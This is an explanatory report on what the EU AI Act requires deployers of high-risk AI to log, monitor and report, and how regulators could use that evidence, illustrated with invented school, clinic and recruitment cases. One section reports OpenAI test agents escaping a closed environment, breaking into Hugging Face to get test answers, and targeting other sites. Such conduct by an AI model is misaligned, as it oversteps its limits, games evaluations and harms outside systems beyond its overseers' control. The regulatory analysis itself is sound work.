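# Deployer Monitoring as Evidence for AI Regulators

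## What are deployers, logs and post-market surveillance?

Post-market surveillance is the search for faults in a product after people have started to use it. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medicines, and transport safety boards do it when they investigate accidents. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that the EU amended in July 2026, applies the same idea to artificial intelligence. The company that makes an AI system knows how it built the system and often what the system produced, but the school, clinic or employer that uses it finds out what happened next. Whether regulators can use what these organizations learn is an open question.

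### Providers, deployers and authorities

The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the Act's definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. This definition covers a school that uses a grading tool it has bought, but not a pupil who asks a chatbot for help at home. One organisation can be both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. For example, a hospital has both roles if it develops an alert and runs it under its own name. The more common problem arises when the provider and deployer are separate organisations linked by a contract.

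Both have their heaviest duties when the system is "high-risk", meaning it falls in a category the Act regulates most strictly, such as exam grading, recruitment or certain medical devices. Most of those duties do not apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amended Act applies the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

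Under the Act, two kinds of body look for faults after a system is sold, and the terms for their work are easy to confuse. Post-market monitoring, defined in Article 3(25), is everything the provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its system, so that it can tell whether it must take corrective or preventive action immediately. A market surveillance authority, defined in Article 3(26), is a national public body that acts under the EU's general regulation on checking products. It can order a provider to correct a system, withdraw it (stop further supply) or recall it (take it back or disable it where it is already running). The authority has the power to act but starts with very little data, while the provider has the data and a commercial interest in what they show. Here, "post-market surveillance" covers the work of both.

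### A school, a clinic and a firm

Three invented cases recur below. In each, the provider runs the software on its own servers, so inputs and outputs pass through those servers. When a deployer runs the software on its own machines, the provider may see far less.

The first is a school whose essay-grading system proposes marks for pupils' examination essays, which a teacher confirms or changes. Such systems are high-risk when the work counts towards a final evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page. The provider sees the essays, the proposed marks and perhaps the teacher's correction, if the teacher makes it inside the software. The school also sees the final recorded mark, any appeals, the pupil's other work, and background such as the pupil having arrived in the country two years ago. No record exists of the mark the essay deserved, and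 the nearest substitute is a second examiner's opinion. Neither the provider nor the school finds out that a mark was too low if the pupil accepts it without complaint.

The clinic has inpatient beds and a deterioration alert. The software uses pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results to calculate how likely a patient is to become critically ill within hours, and pages a nurse when the figure passes a threshold. An AI medical device counts as high-risk when an independent assessor, called a "notified body", has to approve it. In practice, that means roughly Class IIa and above in the EU's ranking of devices by risk, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The provider sees the measurements, the scores and the times of the alerts. The clinic sees whether a nurse came, what the doctor ordered, and whether the patient went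 to intensive care or died. Neither sees how the illness would have progressed without the alert. If a nurse responds, a doctor starts antibiotics and the patient recovers, the file looks the same whether the alert prevented a collapse or the patient was never going to collapse.

The firm uses a CV-screening tool of the type described on the European Commission's *Employment* page. The software compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores or rankings, which recruiters may override but use as a primary input. The provider sees the CVs and the rankings, while the firm sees whom its recruiters interviewed and hired, how the new employees performed, and which applicants complained. Neither can see how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. The firm may also have no data on disability, for example, which it would need to check whether the tool ranks disabled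 applicants lower.

Judging an output requires outcome data, which is information on what turned out to be true or what happened to the person. Deployers are better placed to obtain it than providers are. But in all three cases some of this data does not exist, so no reporting duty can produce it.

### Four kinds of evidence

Deployers' "data" can mean at least four things, which differ in who creates them and what prompts their creation.

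The log is a record of events that the AI system generates automatically. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to keep the log only to the extent that the deployer controls it, and a deployer using remotely hosted software may control little of it. The monitoring record is what the deployer's staff add: checks, overrides, complaints, error counts and reviews. An incident report is an account of a particular event, sent to the provider or to an authority. The Act requires one mainly after a "serious incident", which means an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The fourth kind of evidence is material that the deployer hands over on request when an authority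 investigates and the deployer has to cooperate. It may include logs and monitoring records, but also files that the deployer created for other reasons, such as patient notes or personnel records.

| Kind of evidence | School | Clinic | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Essay number, software version, proposed mark, time | Measurements received, score, time of alert | Applicant number, vacancy, score, rank |
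| Monitoring record | Marks that teachers changed, appeals, results of second marking | Alerts that nurses dismissed, reviews of missed cases | Recruiters' overrides, complaints, shortlisting rates by sex or age |
| Incident report | Notice that the marks broke discrimination law | Notice of a death after the alert failed | Notice that the rankings broke discrimination law |
| Material handed over on request | All scripts and marks from one disputed examination | Patient notes from one ward for one month | Every CV and ranking for one vacancy |

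Investigators use logs and monitoring records for different purposes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) separates the technical context of an incident from its organisational context. The technical context includes how users interacted with the system and what permissions it had. The organisational context includes who was overseeing the system, what safeguards the organisation had documented and how staff could escalate a problem. Logs supply mainly the technical context. If a patient dies after an alert, the log can show that the page went out at 03:12, but investigators need the clinic's own records to establish that one nurse was covering two wards.

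A log accumulates whether or not anything goes wrong, and so does a monitoring record if the deployer is conscientious, whereas incident reports and requests begin with a suspicion. The same authors point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. An authority that received only incident reports would learn about the death on the ward but not about the forty earlier nights when the page came late and the patient happened to be fine.

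### Why pre-release tests are not enough

Deployers' records are useful to regulators mainly because providers cannot find every fault before sale. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for this. The study, done for the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and mainly covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Developers mostly test in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. Many systems can give different outputs for the same input, so a system that passes a test once may fail it the next time. And a model is usually used with other software, and by staff with their own habits, that the test did not include. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, at Stanford University, similarly argue that many risks of the most advanced general-purpose models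 depend heavily on context and may become apparent only after release.

Each of the running examples could go wrong because the people, data or workflow at the deployer differ from what the provider planned for. The provider may have tested its essay grader on scripts by native speakers, while a third of the school's pupils write in a second language. The clinic's laboratory may report a blood value in another unit or take fewer samples at night. The CV tool's designers may have meant the ranking as advice, but the firm's recruiters open only the first ten files, which in effect rejects everyone ranked lower. In that case the software works exactly as tested and the provider's log would look normal, because the fault lies in the recruiters' workflow.

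Who can notice a failure also depends on what kind it is. For AI that serves as a safety component of a product, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list possible failures including false negatives, false positives, loss of availability, late outputs and drift (a gradual change in performance). A provider can measure lateness and downtime from its servers. To count false negatives at the clinic, someone must use the clinic's files to identify the patients who collapsed without an alert. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work along these lines, with developers tracking drift and system stability and the organisations that adopt a professional tool assessing the safety of the clinical workflow. The paper also warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

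Some evidence suggests that automatic detection alone misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. The figure is suggestive at best here, because a person who reports a fault in a cloud service is not much like a teacher who suspects that a mark is unfair. But it does support the narrower point that a provider will not catch everything by watching its own dashboards.

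Providers may not know what their systems are used for. Rao and colleagues quote a 2024 study of transparency among developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. According to the study, these developers do not know how customers use a model unless a deployer monitors the use or passes on what its own customers report. The area deployers can observe most directly is human factors, meaning how people and systems interact. Participants in the NIST workshops gave this area relatively more attention than the published literature did, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it.

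Deployers are not necessarily good observers, however. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, includes deployers, along with developers and governments, among those who fail to grasp AI's effects on society. The school is well placed to notice that the grader treats second-language writers harshly, but its staff may not look for the problem or record what they find.

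### Integration, usage and impact

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the information that becomes available after release into three types. Integration information covers how AI models are built into applications and which companies and industries adopt them. Usage information covers how people use an application in its real setting, and it comes from logs, user feedback and field tests. Impact information covers effects on people and society, including adverse events and near misses.

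Companies that host models tend to have the integration information, and application developers tend to have the usage information. Impact information is scattered among incident reports, surveys of affected people and official statistics. Stein and colleagues wrote about language-based, general-purpose systems, though they think most of their recommendations also apply to other AI. Their work applies well to an essay grader built on a language model but less closely to a deterioration alert, which may come from a single manufacturer that trained and hosts the whole system.

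They argue mainly for connecting the types of monitoring, and CV screening is one of their examples. Usage monitoring might show that many companies rely on the same few screening systems, in which case a bias in one system would shut the same applicants out of every company that uses it. No single firm could discover this from its own records. But a firm can link usage to impact for the people it deals with, because it holds both an applicant's ranking and any complaint that applicant later made. A provider usually has only the ranking, and a national employment survey contains neither. This link between a particular output and a particular consequence is the best reason to want deployers' evidence, and it depends on whether the log and the complaints file use the same applicant number.

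### Reports, searches and rates

An authority can gather such evidence through passive reporting or active surveillance. In passive reporting, it waits for someone to notice an event and report it, as when a dozen teachers write in about harsh marks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse-event reporting, which is usually passive, to monitor what AI does after release. In active surveillance, the authority searches routine records for events, whether or not anyone has reported them. For example, it might ask every school using the grader for all the essays on which a teacher raised the proposed mark by a full grade or more.

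Either method may turn up a signal, a pattern that justifies investigation but does not prove a fault. Twelve letters about second-language pupils are a signal. They may reflect a defect in the grader, or a newspaper article that prompted teachers to write. To interpret the signal, the authority needs a denominator, the number of uses or of people exposed. Suppose each letter concerns one essay that the grader marked too low. Twelve such essays would be an error rate of 4% if second-language pupils wrote 300 essays, but 0.02% if they wrote 60,000. The true rate could be higher in both cases, because some teachers will have noticed a bad mark and not written. The authority cannot tell these two situations apart without a denominator, though even a sound one leaves the harder statistical problems of pooling records from many schools. The log records the total number of essays, but only the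 schools are likely to know how many were by second-language pupils.

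## What does the EU AI Act require deployers to record and report?

The AI Act does not require schools or providers to routinely report how many essays an AI grader has marked, or how many came from second-language pupils. An authority would have to ask for those figures. The Act does require high-risk systems to produce logs, and providers and deployers to keep the logs they control. Deployers must also alert others when something has gone seriously wrong or looks likely to.

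### What goes into the log, and how long it lasts

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick a face out of a crowd. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

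The provider of an essay grader, a deterioration alert or a CV tool has to work out which events are relevant. A grader's provider might conclude that it is enough to log the essay number, software version, proposed mark and time. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that such logs fall short of Article 12 when people and AI share the work, because many consequential failures come from poor delegation or oversight rather than a single bad output. By that argument, the log should also show what the teacher did with the proposed mark. This reading fits the purposes that Article 12 gives for logging, but the biometric list counts against it, because legislators explicitly required a record of the human check for that category only.

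Article 19 requires the provider to keep the system's logs, according to the copy of the Act in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Article 26(6) places a matching duty on the deployer, according to the European Commission's text of the article. Each party must keep only the logs under its control, so a school that uses a remotely hosted grader may have none to keep. Providers and deployers must keep their logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

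Some faults take longer than six months to surface. Suppose pupils sit an examination in June and the provider deletes the log in December. The following summer, the school compares two years' results and suspects that the grader marks second-language pupils down, but nobody can recover the marks it proposed in the first year. To suit the system's purpose, an examination log arguably needs to be kept at least until all appeals have ended, but the Act gives no figure above six months.

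The gap is larger outside the log. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system, but Article 26 has no general duty to record what they find, sets no retention period for records of overrides, complaints or errors, and does not require anyone to collect outcome data. A school could perhaps comply by having an attentive teacher watch the grader and call the provider when something looks wrong. The Act is most specific about the log, which the provider can often see anyway, and largely leaves deployers to decide what monitoring records to keep.

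### What deployers tell providers

Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, "where relevant", pass information to the provider as Article 72 lays down. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data, "which may be provided by deployers" or collected from other sources. The cross-reference is circular because Article 72 does not oblige deployers to tell the provider anything, or the provider to ask deployers for anything in particular.

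A stricter reading is possible. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's technical requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy under Article 15. The provider of an essay grader cannot measure accuracy in real use without second marks, which only schools can supply, so it arguably has to ask for them. It could use the instructions that deployers must follow to tell schools to have a second examiner mark one essay in fifty and return the results. But a provider that did not want to know how accurate its system was could ask for much less.

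The Commission could have narrowed this freedom through the post-market monitoring plan, the document in which a provider sets out how it will collect and review such data. The original Act called for a binding template by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced that with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deployer duties begin. The stated aim is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. However, two providers may then collect different data from schools, in different formats, which would make their graders hard to compare. The amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, but sets no deadline for them.

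The provider does not have to send its findings to an authority either, unless there is a risk or a serious incident. Under Article 20, a provider that becomes aware of a risk must investigate it, together with any deployer that reported it, and inform the authority. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which an authority can request.

### Notices that reach an authority

Article 26(5) requires a deployer to notify an authority if it identifies a serious incident, or if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. "Risk" here means, roughly, a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable for the system's purpose. The deployer does not have to wait for harm, so a risk notice can cover near misses that the definition of a serious incident leaves out, such as the forty nights on which the clinic's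 page came late. But the deployer must also stop using the system, so it may be slow to send the notice.

The table combines these duties with the provider's deadlines from the European Commission's *Article 73*. A "widespread infringement" is, in short, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

| What has happened | Who must act | Who receives the information | Time limit |
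|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring has produced relevant information | Deployer | Provider | None stated |
| Use as instructed may present a risk | Deployer | Provider or distributor, and authority | Without undue delay |
| Deployer has identified a serious incident | Deployer | Provider first, then importer or distributor, and authority | Immediately |
| Serious incident: widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider | Authority | 2 days at most |
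| Serious incident: death | Provider | Authority | 10 days at most |
| Any other serious incident | Provider | Authority | 15 days at most |

The limits in days are maximums. The provider must ordinarily report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The provider may send an incomplete report first, and must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead, with the necessary changes.

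### The draft guidance on serious incidents

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page gives 26 September 2025 as the draft's date and 7 November as the deadline for comments. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have followed by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is therefore not binding, though it is the best available indication of how the Commission understands the law. The draft is also visibly unfinished, with only a bracketed ellipsis in place of an example for medical devices.

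The Commission's draft guidance is broad in places, counting misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as incidents or malfunctions. Harm can also be indirect, as when a physician chooses the wrong treatment by relying on software that misread a medical image. Serious harm to health includes a longer stay in hospital. Deployers must notify the provider "immediately", which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's obligations. A small school could then have to give an authority a risk assessment of software it cannot inspect.

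Other parts of the draft are narrow. It excludes harm that results from wrong and unexpected use by staff. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers any breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, but the Commission would require reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale". Its reason is that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action.

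That filter would save the authorities time, but a single deployer often cannot see the scale of a problem. A school that finds five discriminatory marks does not know whether it is alone or one of 300 schools with five each. If every school decides that five is not a large number, no one reports any of the 1,500 marks. The provider could add them up if the schools told it about them, but the first half of Article 26(5) states their duty to do so only vaguely.

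### Impact assessments and lists of users

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a stand-alone high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Under Article 27(3), deployers must notify the market surveillance authority of the results on a standard form. The European Parliament and Council have since allowed deployers to include or refer to parts of an existing data protection assessment, and told the Commission's AI Office to prepare a questionnaire with an automated tool.

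An impact assessment is a forecast. It describes who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, but it doesn't record actual failures. It could still help with surveillance, because it must state how long and how often the deployer intends to use the system. An authority could use that information as a rough denominator for a failure rate, and would also know whom to ask for better figures.

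Public authorities must separately register their use of stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database. A regulator could use these registrations and the impact assessments to compile a reasonable list of the state schools that use a particular grading system. No comparable list of private employers exists, because an ordinary firm that screens CVs with such a system neither files an assessment nor registers its use.

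Article 26 requires deployers to report periodically to authorities only on their use of "post-remote biometric identification" systems, for example to search recorded footage for a suspect's face. Deployers must submit these reports annually to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. The reports exclude sensitive operational data, and one report may cover several deployments. No article requires a school, clinic or firm to send its logs to an authority at regular intervals.

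### What authorities can demand

If an authority makes a reasoned request, Article 21 requires the provider to hand over the documents that show its system complies with the Act, and to give access to the logs under its control. The European Commission's *Article 74* adds access to the provider's training, validation and testing data sets. An authority can also obtain the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. The authority could then determine how the provider built and tested the grader, but not whether a particular pupil deserved a better mark.

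The authority has to get that information from the deployer. Article 74(1) applies the EU's general law on product checks, Regulation 2019/1020, to AI systems and treats deployers as "economic operators" under that law. Article 14 of the regulation lets authorities demand documents and data on a product's compliance and technical aspects, and ask how many units are on the market. They can also inspect without notice, enter business premises and open investigations on their own initiative. Article 26(12) of the AI Act also obliges deployers to cooperate. An authority can therefore require a school that uses an AI grader to produce its logs and records of overrides, and probably its second marks as well. The school might refuse to supply pupils' results in later years, because they are less closely related to the grader's "technical aspects".

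An authority could arguably use these powers for active surveillance by sending the same request each year to every school that uses a particular grader, because Article 14 does not require suspicion before an authority asks for data. The authority must act proportionately, however, and could more easily defend a request for counts or a small sample than a demand for every essay. Even a lawful request would yield only the data each school had happened to keep.

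Under Article 75a(6), added by the 2026 amendment, the AI Office can order an operator to retain all the data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance, which would stop a provider from deleting logs after six months. This power covers only the systems under the Office's exclusive charge. These are AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, with exceptions that include medical devices. The European Parliament and Council describe the power as additional to those of a market surveillance authority, which implies that national authorities don't have it under the Act, though national law may give it to them. The procedural rules for the Office's cases are still being drafted, according to Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

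The AI Office has exclusive authority over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. If an essay grader runs on its provider's own language model, the Office can freeze the provider's logs, but a school outside that group remains under its national authority. The provider sends incident reports about such a grader to the AI Office, which passes the relevant information to the authority in the provider's home country. If a school in Portugal used a grader from an Irish company, that information would go to the Irish authority. The Portuguese authority would depend on the school's own notice or on cooperation between authorities.

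Article 77 gives bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law, such as equality commissions, access to information and documentation under the Act. In the amended version, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

### When the duties start

The rules on logs, impact assessments and deployers are all in Chapter III of the Act. The 2026 amendment postponed that chapter to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (listed in Annex III) and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). It did not postpone Chapter IX, which covers provider monitoring, incident reporting and the authorities' powers. Chapter IX has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows. On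 paper, providers of high-risk systems must therefore already monitor them and report serious incidents, more than a year before any deployer has to keep a log.

The reporting duty probably has nothing to apply to yet. The postponed part of Chapter III includes Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, and the technical requirements against which providers must evaluate their systems under Article 72. Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle. If a high-risk system was on sale or in use before the Chapter III date in December 2027, the Act applies to its providers and deployers only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards, although the outright prohibitions apply regardless. Every high-risk system in use today predates that date. On this wording, a provider that learned of a serious incident in January 2027 would have no duty under Article 73 to report it.

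The legislators may have deliberately left Chapter IX alone when they moved the date of Chapter III. In support of this reading, the Commission told providers in its 2025 consultation that incident reporting would begin in August 2026. But the consultation came before the amendment, and the amendment's recitals do not explain why the two chapters' dates differ. As a result, authorities have had a legal framework for surveillance since August 2026 without a dependable supply of evidence about high-risk systems. They may also lack a baseline when the deployer duties begin, because nobody will have been required to keep logs before then.

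The exemption for older systems will limit the evidence long after 2027. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that it covers a type and model, not just the copies already sold. A provider that lawfully sold one copy before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A firm could buy such a CV tool in 2029 and have none of the duties described here. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

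| Deployer and system | New system | Older system with an unchanged design |
|---|---|---|
| State school, essay grader | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030 |
| Public hospital, deterioration alert | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2030 |
| Private firm, CV tool | 2 December 2027 | No date |

The number of systems that stay exempt depends on what counts as a significant change. Providers update software constantly, and a grader given a new language model every year would probably lose its exemption soon. Minor retraining is harder to classify. At first, authorities are likely to learn more about new and redesigned systems than about old ones, whose original tests may be the most out of date.

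### The school

Suppose a state school begins using a new AI essay grader in 2028. The school files an impact assessment and registers its use, and the provider hosts the software and keeps the log. During the June exams, teachers raise the grader's proposed mark by a full grade on 12 of the 300 essays by second-language pupils.

Because the teachers corrected the marks, no pupil has suffered a loss and there is no serious incident. The school should tell the provider, since a pattern like this is surely "relevant". If the school believes that the grader may discriminate even when staff use it as instructed, it must also notify the authority and stop using the grader. If it instead concludes that its teachers' review is working as the provider intended, the authority hears nothing. If the teachers had missed the errors, the school might have breached discrimination law, but 12 marks would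 probably not count as "large scale" under the Commission's draft. The authority's best chance of finding out would be to ask several schools for their overrides before the logs expired.

### The clinic

Because the clinic's alert is a medical device, Article 73(10) limits notification under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental-rights law. If the alert fails and a patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745), which has its own rules on serious incidents. This avoids duplicate reports. The absence of deaths from AI Act notifications for medical devices is therefore no evidence that those devices are safe.

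The clinic's own reporting duty is less clear. Article 26(5) requires deployers to report every serious incident, including a death, to the provider and the authorities. Article 73(10) limits "the notification of serious incidents" but does not specify whose notifications it limits. Read literally, Article 26 requires the clinic to notify the AI Act authority of a death that the manufacturer need not report under the same Act. The draft guidance does not address this.

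One fault can also fall under both laws. Suppose the alert pages late for patients from one ethnic group, because the provider trained it mostly on data from other groups, and two of those patients die. The deaths are reported under device law, and the discrimination is reported under the AI Act to an authority that the member state has chosen for the purpose. Under Article 74(3), the authority that oversees medical devices usually enforces the AI Act for them too, but a state may choose a different one. Investigators then have to bring the two reports together.

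The log could also shrink. The new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, so that some AI Act duties can be reduced. The Commission may limit Articles 12, 19 and 21, among others, but not Article 26. The clinic would still have to keep whatever its alert recorded, but the alert might record less. The amendment bars the Commission from lowering the overall level of protection, so any reduction should depend on device law requiring a comparable record.

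### The firm

A private firm that buys a new CV tool does not have to file an impact assessment or register its use. It must tell applicants that it uses the system and keep any logs under its control. The Commission's draft lists a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender as an example of a reportable breach of fundamental rights. To recognise such a breach, the firm has to compare how the tool ranks different groups, but no provision clearly requires it to do so.

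Article 4a of the amended Act removes one obstacle to that comparison by allowing deployers to process sensitive data, such as information on disability or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. It does not require them to look for bias, and it forbids them to pass the sensitive data to other parties. The firm could work out what share of disabled applicants reached the shortlist and could presumably send that percentage to the provider. It could not rely on Article 4a to send the underlying records for the provider to combine with those of other firms.

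The draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use. The recruiters' habit of opening only the first ten files probably counts as foreseeable, because the provider of a system that ranks applicants should expect recruiters to stop before the end of the list. The provider has an incentive to argue otherwise, however, and the firm may never raise the matter itself. The firm's records are more likely to reach an authority after a rejected applicant complains to an equality body. That body could then use Article 77 to ask the market surveillance authority for the logs, if the firm or the provider still has them.

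## What do other AI rules ask of deployers?

If a school's essay grader runs on a language model from another company, that company has duties under a different part of the AI Act. Outside the EU, the school would be subject to a different law or none. These regimes differ in who must report, what triggers a report, and whether a deployer's evidence can reach the authority without passing through the provider. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own, but most of these laws require nothing of deployers.

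### The model underneath the application

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The article doesn't require a company that builds a grader on such a model, or a school that uses the grader, to report anything.

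The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025, spells out how a provider can comply. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. The deadlines for a signatory's first report on an incident are largely the same as for high-risk systems, plus a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

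The Code gives downstream evidence a modest role. Under Measure 9.1, signatories must make it easier for users, companies that build on the model and other third parties to report serious incidents to the signatory or the authorities, by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available". A model provider could probably satisfy the measure with a web page and an email address. Measure 3.5 lists further ways to learn from use, including end-user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and frequent dialogue with affected people. Signatories must take these examples into account, but the examples are not minimum requirements.

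The Code goes further than the high-risk rules in two ways. Incident reports must include any connected patterns the provider found during monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses. Signatories must also keep their incident documentation for at least five years, whereas the minimum for a high-risk system's logs is six months. The drafters' reason is that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and may be overwritten before the provider hears of it. This applies more to a model provider than to most companies, because there may be two organisations between it and the pupil whose essay received the wrong mark.

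The AI Office itself has opened three channels, but none fits the school well. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the first, which takes complaints that a model provider has broken the rules for general-purpose models, but only from companies that build systems on the model. The second, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, is open to any person or organisation, but it excludes complaints about those rules and covers only AI systems that the Office supervises exclusively. The third, a whistleblower tool, lets individuals with a professional connection to an AI provider or deployer report anonymously if they wish.

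The grader's provider could therefore complain about the model, but the school could complain about the grader only if that provider also made the model. All three channels are for suspected violations, and a teacher who has found a dozen odd marks rarely knows whether anyone has broken the law. The school can still write to the AI Office, but no rule requires the Office to collect or compare such letters.

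### OpenAI's report on Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was the first prominent test of Article 55. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks in a test environment with no internet access. Agents built on the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, to get the test answers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that the agent was its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI also notified the AI Office.

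Lawyers disagree about whether the incident had to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents may not have to be. Other lawyers say laboratory tests fall outside the Act because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, found it unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

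The threshold for reporting is also uncertain. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks, so a break-in at a software company would have to qualify as serious harm to property, or perhaps as a breach of data protection rights. The Code explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches and applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. OpenAI has signed it, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* notes that even the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open.

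OpenAI's handling of two other incidents suggests that it read the duty narrowly. Independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September 2026). The Commission confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report. OpenAI has said that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. Euractiv also counted as unreported an incident in which agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving a report on that incident but would not say when, so both accounts can be true if OpenAI filed late.

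The outsiders in these cases were not deployers, but they were in a deployer's position. They could see effects that the authority could not, and the AI Act did not require them to pass the evidence on. In the RubyGems case, the public learned of the incident from the researchers, not from a filing. The AI Office has since found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting cited by Constantin. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred and where these had affected the EU. If the authority received its own reports from users, it could check the companies' answers against them.

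### State laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with extremely large amounts of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Arnold and Llerena note that these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically.

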